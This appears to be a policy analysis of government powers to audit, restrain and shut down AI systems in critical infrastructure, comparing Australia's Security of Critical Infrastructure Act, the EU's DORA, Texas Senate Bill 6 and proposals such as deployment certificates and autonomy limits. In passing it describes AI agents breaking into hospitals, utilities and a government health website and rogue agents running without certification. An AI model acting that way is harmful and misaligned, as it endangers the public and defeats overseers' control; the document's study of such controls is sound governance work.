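The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 now covers 11 sectors, including energy, transport, communications, health care, and data storage or processing. It binds both private companies and state-owned enterprises. The *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (Slay, 2026) describes it as a way for the government to see who controls this infrastructure, check how operators manage the risks, and intervene if a failure would do national damage.

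Companies, and anyone with a stake of 10 percent or more, must tell Australia's Department of Home Affairs who owns, controls and operates each critical asset. The department keeps this information in a private register, according to the Federal Register of Legislation (2025). An official could use the register to find the company behind a data center, but probably not the AI models running there. Companies must also report a cyber incident to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, within 12 hours if it materially disrupts an essential service and within 72 hours if the effects are smaller.

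In a serious incident, the Minister for Home Affairs can authorize the head of the department to demand information from a company or order it to take a particular action. The Minister must first conclude that no other regulatory system offers an effective response. Amendments in 2024 extended these orders from cyberattacks to other kinds of incident, as the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *Cyber security legislative reforms* explains. If a company can't or won't deal with a cyber incident, the Minister can also, with the agreement of the Prime Minister and the Defence Minister, ask the Australian Signals Directorate to step in. Its staff may then enter the premises, alter software and disconnect computers.

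These powers would suit the Brown white paper's main example, in which an agent on rented racks breaks into hospitals and utilities. The attack would harm critical assets, and the Minister can also direct other companies in the 11 sectors, apparently including the colocation company. Officials could order that company to cut power to the racks, and could send in government technicians if it refused. No American emergency law gives equivalent powers. The powers fit robotaxis less well, because a public transport network counts as critical only if it can handle at least five million passenger journeys a month.

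The government hasn't announced any use of its power to send in its own staff, so how fast this would work is unknown. The power also doesn't apply abroad. Slay notes that many operators in remote areas depend on foreign satellite services that the Act doesn't cover. The Act similarly wouldn't cover an AI agent on a foreign server.

### How the Australian Act has performed

Slay carried out the review between November 2025 and January 2026, using 50 written submissions, a survey of 89 people and meetings with more than 600. Participants said the Act had improved incident reporting and made boards pay more attention to weaknesses in their infrastructure. But Slay concluded that the Act needed "major legislative change", partly because the government rarely enforced it.

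Company boards mostly vouch for their own risk programs. Some companies complained that they were paying to comply while competitors weren't. Slay recommended real penalties and suggested that qualified outsiders check the programs. Most respondents thought the Act was poorly equipped for new threats. The Act doesn't explicitly address dependence on foreign AI services or the poisoning of training data.

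Slay cites one piece of evidence that such rules help, a 2025 survey of 330 industrial security professionals by the training company SANS. Regulated sites had about as many incidents as unregulated ones but 50 percent fewer financial losses and safety impacts. The respondents reported their own experience, and regulated sites may be better funded to begin with, so the rules may explain only part of the difference.

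Section 32 of the Act gives the Minister a general power to order an operator to do something, or stop doing it, if there is a risk to national security. The Department of Home Affairs' *Proposed amendments to the Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026) attributes delays in using this power to two preconditions. The domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, must first issue a formal adverse assessment of the company, and the Minister must be satisfied that no other regulatory system could reduce the risk. The second condition gives a company grounds to argue at length that another regulator should handle the matter.

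The department proposed replacing the formal assessment with ASIO advice and requiring the Minister only to consider whether another regulator could do better. The Minister would still have to negotiate in good faith before giving a direction, so section 32 is poorly suited to stopping an AI agent within hours.

A second proposal, more useful for AI, would let the Minister direct a company or a whole class of companies to stop using a particular vendor's product, isolate it from other systems or buy no more of it. The government could tell every water utility to disconnect one vendor's AI agent without needing any power over the vendor. Before directing a whole class, the Minister would have to publish a notice and invite comments. The department was preparing a bill after a consultation that closed on May 1, 2026.

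The Act still covers AI unevenly. According to Mondaq's *Security Of Critical Infrastructure*, stricter risk rules took effect on June 10, 2026 for electricity, gas, water, freight and some other assets, but not for data storage or processing. Gilbert + Tobin's *Strengthening critical infrastructure resilience* (2026) reported that an earlier draft would have required operators to be able to run their critical systems for at least three months while other networks were down. A utility that could do that would also cope better if an AI model were suddenly withdrawn.

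Australia plans a separate regulator for the largest AI developers. On November 10, 2026, the government said it would require them to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The same day, it released the recommendations of a review of how an OpenAI agent infiltrated a government health website. The plan would give officials a right to audit developers, but the announced duties don't include obeying a shutdown order, and there is no draft law yet.

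### DORA and the suppliers of banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It addresses these firms' dependence on technology companies that financial regulators had little power over.

Under DORA, a contract with a supplier that supports a critical or important function must let the financial firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator inspect the supplier. Firms can pool these audits, as a group of European banks and insurers was already doing with large cloud firms before DORA applied. If the insurer with the AI claims agent were in the EU and depended on the agent to settle claims, its contracts with the model's developer and the cloud firm would probably need to include these inspection rights.

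Financial firms must also keep a register of their technology contracts and give it to regulators. EU authorities used the registers to identify the suppliers the whole sector depended on, and in November 2025 they named 19 as critical. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the colocation companies Equinix and Digital Realty, and telecommunications carriers such as Orange and Deutsche Telekom, so it covers several layers of the infrastructure that an AI agent runs on. It doesn't include any company known mainly for developing AI models.

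One of the EU's three financial supervisors acts as lead overseer for each critical supplier. It can demand documents, investigate and inspect premises. A supplier that resists can face daily penalties of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. The overseer can inspect a site outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the foreign government does not object. A critical supplier based outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within a year, or financial firms can't keep using it.

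The overseer has less power to change what a supplier does. It issues recommendations, and the supplier has 60 days to say whether it will follow them. If the supplier refuses, national regulators can, as a last resort, order their banks and insurers to suspend their use of the service. Such an order would stop the insurer from using the agent but leave the agent running for its other customers.

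Oversight of the 19 suppliers is too new to judge, and the supervisors don't appear to have published any penalties. DORA covers outages and security, so an auditor would be more likely to check whether the claims agent could go offline than whether it was treating claimants fairly.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas's rule on disconnection equipment at large new data centers comes from Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025. The state's utility commission can lower the rule's 75-megawatt threshold.

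Under the law, once ERCOT has used up most of the reserves it can buy in a power shortage, it can have utilities tell large customers to start backup generators or reduce demand. If ERCOT then has to order power cuts, utilities can use the equipment to disconnect the sites. The equipment requirement applies to sites connected after 2025, and some critical industrial customers are exempt.

Applicants must also disclose their backup generation, say whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in Texas, and pay at least $100,000 for an initial study. These rules discourage speculative requests and help ERCOT know what a site can do in an emergency, but they don't require applicants to say what the computers are for.

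Texas could pass such a law because it controls both its grid and its retail electricity service. PJM proposed something similar, but FERC rejected most of it as an intrusion on the states. There is no public record yet of ERCOT using the new powers in a real shortage. The first stage also assumes that the data center keeps computing on its own generators, and the law does not cover sites that never connect to the Texas grid.

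### Proposals for AI

The table sets out the main proposals for applying this kind of authority to AI.

| Proposal | Power it would supply | Owner it would bind | What it would miss | Tried or only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on grid connection | Audit before connection; restraint if the supply is interruptible | Data center owner, through its utility | Sites with their own generation, most existing sites, foreign computing | Tried for energy use and cryptocurrency mining, not AI |
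| Register of large loads | Audit of basic facts | Data center owner | Tenants, models, small sites | FERC has approved PJM's; none records AI use |
| AI as a critical infrastructure sector | Audit, mainly through incident reports | Developers, cloud firms and chipmakers | Any power to restrain or shut down | On paper in the US |
| AI as a public utility | Audit and restraint | Developers or data center owners | Foreign models and published weights | Tried for electricity and telephones, not AI |
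| Deployment certificates | All three, if other companies check the certificate | Deployer | Agents that run without permission | On paper |
| Limits on autonomy by sector | Restraint | Infrastructure owner that uses AI | Agents attacking from outside | On paper as a general scheme |

### Conditions on a grid connection

A large data center normally needs a grid connection, so a utility could ask what the site is for before connecting it. Under this proposal, the owner of a very large site would have to say who will use the computers, whether they will train or run leading AI models, and how staff would shut them down. The utility could leave judging the answers to an AI or cybersecurity agency and wait for its approval, much as utilities already wait for an electrical inspector's.

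Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, charges a separate rate to cryptocurrency miners with at least 50 kilowatts of equipment. They must cut their demand to 5 percent of its recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. If a customer connects for another purpose and the utility finds it mining within five years, different connection costs apply. Ireland requires new data centers to provide power generation, and Singapore awards data center capacity through a government-run competition.

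Hydro-Québec's rules suggest that a utility can attach conditions to a type of computing and later check whether the customer told the truth about it. Checking would be harder for AI, because a cryptocurrency mine does one thing all day. A cloud data center may run a dangerous agent alongside a payroll system, and the utility couldn't tell them apart by their power use. If the data center's owner only rents out space, it may not know what is running either.

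Ongoing conditions on a site's power supply would be more useful than questions asked only once, because the software will change long after the site opens. But the conditions would work only as long as the site needed the grid. Strict conditions would give developers another reason to build their own gas plants, so the rules would have to cover on-site generation too. In the US, each state would probably set its own conditions for retail customers, and a developer could choose the state with the most lenient ones.

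A register of large loads, like PJM's, is a milder version of the same idea. EU data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must already report their energy and water use every year. Neither scheme was built to find an AI agent, which may move between buildings within a day. For that purpose, the most useful entry would be the phone number of someone at each site who can cut off a single tenant at any hour. Such a list would also help attackers, which is a good reason to keep it private, as Australia does.

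### AI as a critical sector or a utility

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the president to make AI the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* defines the sector to include model developers, data centers, chipmakers and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. Designation would give the sector a lead federal agency and subject it to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. ARI also wants Congress to direct CISA to set up a task force that would audit the security of AI data centers and help develop enforceable standards.

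The audits would fill a gap in the oversight of cloud firms, but ARI mainly wants to protect AI companies from thieves, saboteurs and foreign governments. An agency with that job would check whether someone could steal a model's weights, and might have no power over a model that was doing damage.

In 2024 the government declined similar requests to create sectors for space systems and the bioeconomy. Officials said space was already part of many other sectors and the risks to the bioeconomy weren't unique enough. ARI replies that AI faces distinctive risks, such as poisoned training data, that no existing regulator can manage. This argument is reasonable for AI models but weaker for data centers, which already belong to the information technology sector.

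Designating a sector as critical can also have very little effect. Australia has listed space technology as a critical sector since its reforms of 2021 and 2022 but has never specified which space assets count. Most satellite and launch operators therefore have no enforceable duties under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, as Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *SOCI in space* (2026) explains. The government proposed four classes of space asset only in July 2026.

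In *AI's Dirty Secret*, Bolden looks back instead to the state commissions that control electricity companies' prices and building plans. Bolden thinks AI infrastructure has no comparable institution and wants local decisions to fit within regional and national plans. The essay is mostly about where data centers go and who pays for the water and power lines, so a commission on this model could refuse to approve a data center but would have little authority over the software in it.

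A commission could go further and regulate AI developers as utilities, with continuing authority to examine their records and set conditions on their service. The usual argument for utility regulation, that building two sets of power lines is wasteful, is weaker for AI because several companies already sell competing models. Utilities must also normally serve every customer who pays, and need permission to abandon a service. A developer under those rules might hesitate to withdraw a dangerous model, something Anthropic did in a few hours in June.

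### Deployment certificates

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes requiring a certificate for each use of an AI system, similar to the one aircraft need before they can carry passengers. A hospital and a power company using the same model would need separate certificates.

An applicant would submit evidence such as test results, security reports and monitoring plans. Each document would get a digital fingerprint so that anyone could detect later changes. An assessor would then score the system from 0 to 100 on its risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. The system would have to reach the threshold on every score to be approved, so good test results couldn't make up for an unreliable off switch. For critical infrastructure, the low end of each score's margin of error would also have to reach the threshold.

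The certificate would be a signed file that a computer could check, stating what the system may do and under what conditions. It would expire, and the issuer could revoke it after an accident or a major change to the model and post the revocation where insurers, regulators and infrastructure owners would see it. Saparning expects insurers to do much of the enforcement by refusing to cover uncertified systems.

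The proposal is attractive because a cloud firm or utility could check a certificate without understanding the AI. It could also give a regulator the power to audit, restrain and shut down a system, because the applicant has to supply evidence, accept conditions and stop if the certificate is revoked.

The scoring needs more work, though. Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm but requires a high score for approval, which, taken literally, would favor dangerous systems. Saparning presumably means a scale on which higher is safer, and the definition is easy to fix. Producing a meaningful score out of 100 for alignment is much harder, and the proposal doesn't identify a test that could do so.

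Revoking a certificate also might not stop an AI system. Websites have used digital certificates for decades, and browsers have often accepted a revoked one when they couldn't reach the service that lists revocations. In a similar outage, a cloud firm would have to choose whether to run systems it couldn't check, and refusing them all might take down a hospital's software. A rogue agent would never apply for a certificate, so the scheme would stop it only if every cloud firm refused to run uncertified software.

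Saparning reports no trial. The nearest working example is California's permit for driverless cars. The permit uses no scores, and it works partly because a robotaxi is much easier to spot than a program on a server.

### Limits on autonomy

The last proposal would limit what AI may do without human involvement, depending on the sector and on how serious a mistake could be. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes four levels of oversight for AI in critical infrastructure.

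| Level | What people do | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Nothing routine, since the system works within preset safety limits | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watch and step in if needed | Predictive maintenance |
| Human in the loop | Approve each important action first | Restoring service after a failure |
| Human in command | Set the goals and limits | Large disasters and cyberwarfare |

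They argue that AI performs worst in events unlike its training data, which are common in a crisis, so people should have more control when conditions become unusual. For transport, they recommend that people supervise AI in routine operation and approve its actions or take command in emergencies.

The San Francisco blackout complicates this advice, because Waymo's cars blocked streets while they waited for human confirmation. A rule requiring human approval in emergencies would therefore also need to require either enough staff to give it or a safe way for the machine to continue when nobody answers.

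People may also approve whatever the system recommends. ARI cites a review of 74 studies from health care, aviation and the military which found that human oversight gets worse when an automated system offers an answer. A regulator could check that a grid company's engineer approved an action but would struggle to tell whether the engineer had thought about it.

Even so, this looks like one of the easier proposals to adopt, because infrastructure owners already have regulators who could write the limits into existing rules. The EU AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems but does not specify these levels. The scheme would restrain AI that a utility chooses to use, but not an agent attacking the utility from outside.

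### Definitions that cover too much

Any of these rules would need to define what it covers, and the American definition of critical infrastructure is extremely broad. *Critical Risks*, published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, points out that the 16 sectors include cosmetics makers, vanpools, casinos and shopping centers. By CISA's figures, three of the sectors account for more than half of the economy. Those figures may count some businesses twice, but the definition would still be very broad if the true share were smaller.

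The Mercatus Center argues that the government defined the critical infrastructure sectors broadly to share information about threats, and that an overly long list does little harm for that purpose. Regulation based on the same list, it says, could reach almost anything. For example, a 2023 Senate bill that its sponsors presented as light-touch might have covered a driverless Lyft, because the transportation sector includes ride-sharing. The center wants Congress to write a much shorter list of systems the country can't do without.

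Precise definitions also leave gaps. Australia's Act covers power generators above 30 megawatts, but Slay found that companies controlling many small batteries and solar panels have no duties under it, even if the devices' combined capacity exceeds 30 megawatts. Some universities have decided that none of their research counts as critical infrastructure.

A short list works for rules that protect important sites, but a dangerous AI agent may be running in a building that nobody would think to list. Australia's incident powers handle this better because they start from harm to a critical asset and let the Minister direct other companies that can help stop the harm.

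### Power in one office

An authority that can give orders to power companies, carriers and data centers could do a lot of damage if it misused that power. In its submission on the 2026 proposals, the Australian Institute of Company Directors accepted ministerial directions as an appropriate last resort but objected to an "expansion of unfettered Ministerial powers" (AICD (2026)).

"Unfettered" overstates the Minister's power, since the Minister would have to show that a direction was reasonably necessary, and courts could review it. But the government doesn't plan to publish the directions, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a minister was treating one company more harshly than its rivals. American companies had the same worry about the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic. Publishing a short notice afterward, without the security details, would help outsiders check.

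Rules that require data centers to identify their customers carry a different risk. The government could use the information to watch political opponents or journalists who rent computing. Limiting disclosure to the largest users would reduce that risk but would miss smaller users.

The Cruise case suggests that a single body would also be easier to mislead. Australia keeps its other regulators and requires the Minister to consult them, which is slower but safer.

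### Costs to operators

Nobody has a good estimate of what such powers would cost. Most of the 50 submissions on Australia's proposals gave no cost figures, so officials held more meetings to ask about costs, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Consultation on proposed amendments to the Ministerial Directions Powers*. Operators of industrial equipment said that replacing a risky product could require planned outages, testing and another regulator's approval. Cloud and data center companies worried about customers whose services shared the same systems.

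The Australian government's answer was to allow gradual changes and temporary safeguards where a company couldn't remove a product immediately. Companies that followed one of the new kinds of direction in good faith would also be protected from damages claims. An American utility that obeys a section 202(c) order has no such protection against claims from its customers. This protection might be the easiest part of the Australian model to copy.

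Under the proposal, the maximum penalty for ignoring a direction would rise from 412,500 to 3.3 million Australian dollars, a tiny sum for Amazon or Microsoft but harder for a smaller company to absorb. The fixed costs of audits and certificates would also be a much greater burden for a small firm, such as a vendor that sells forecasts to a few utilities. If such firms left the market, utilities would depend even more on the largest suppliers.
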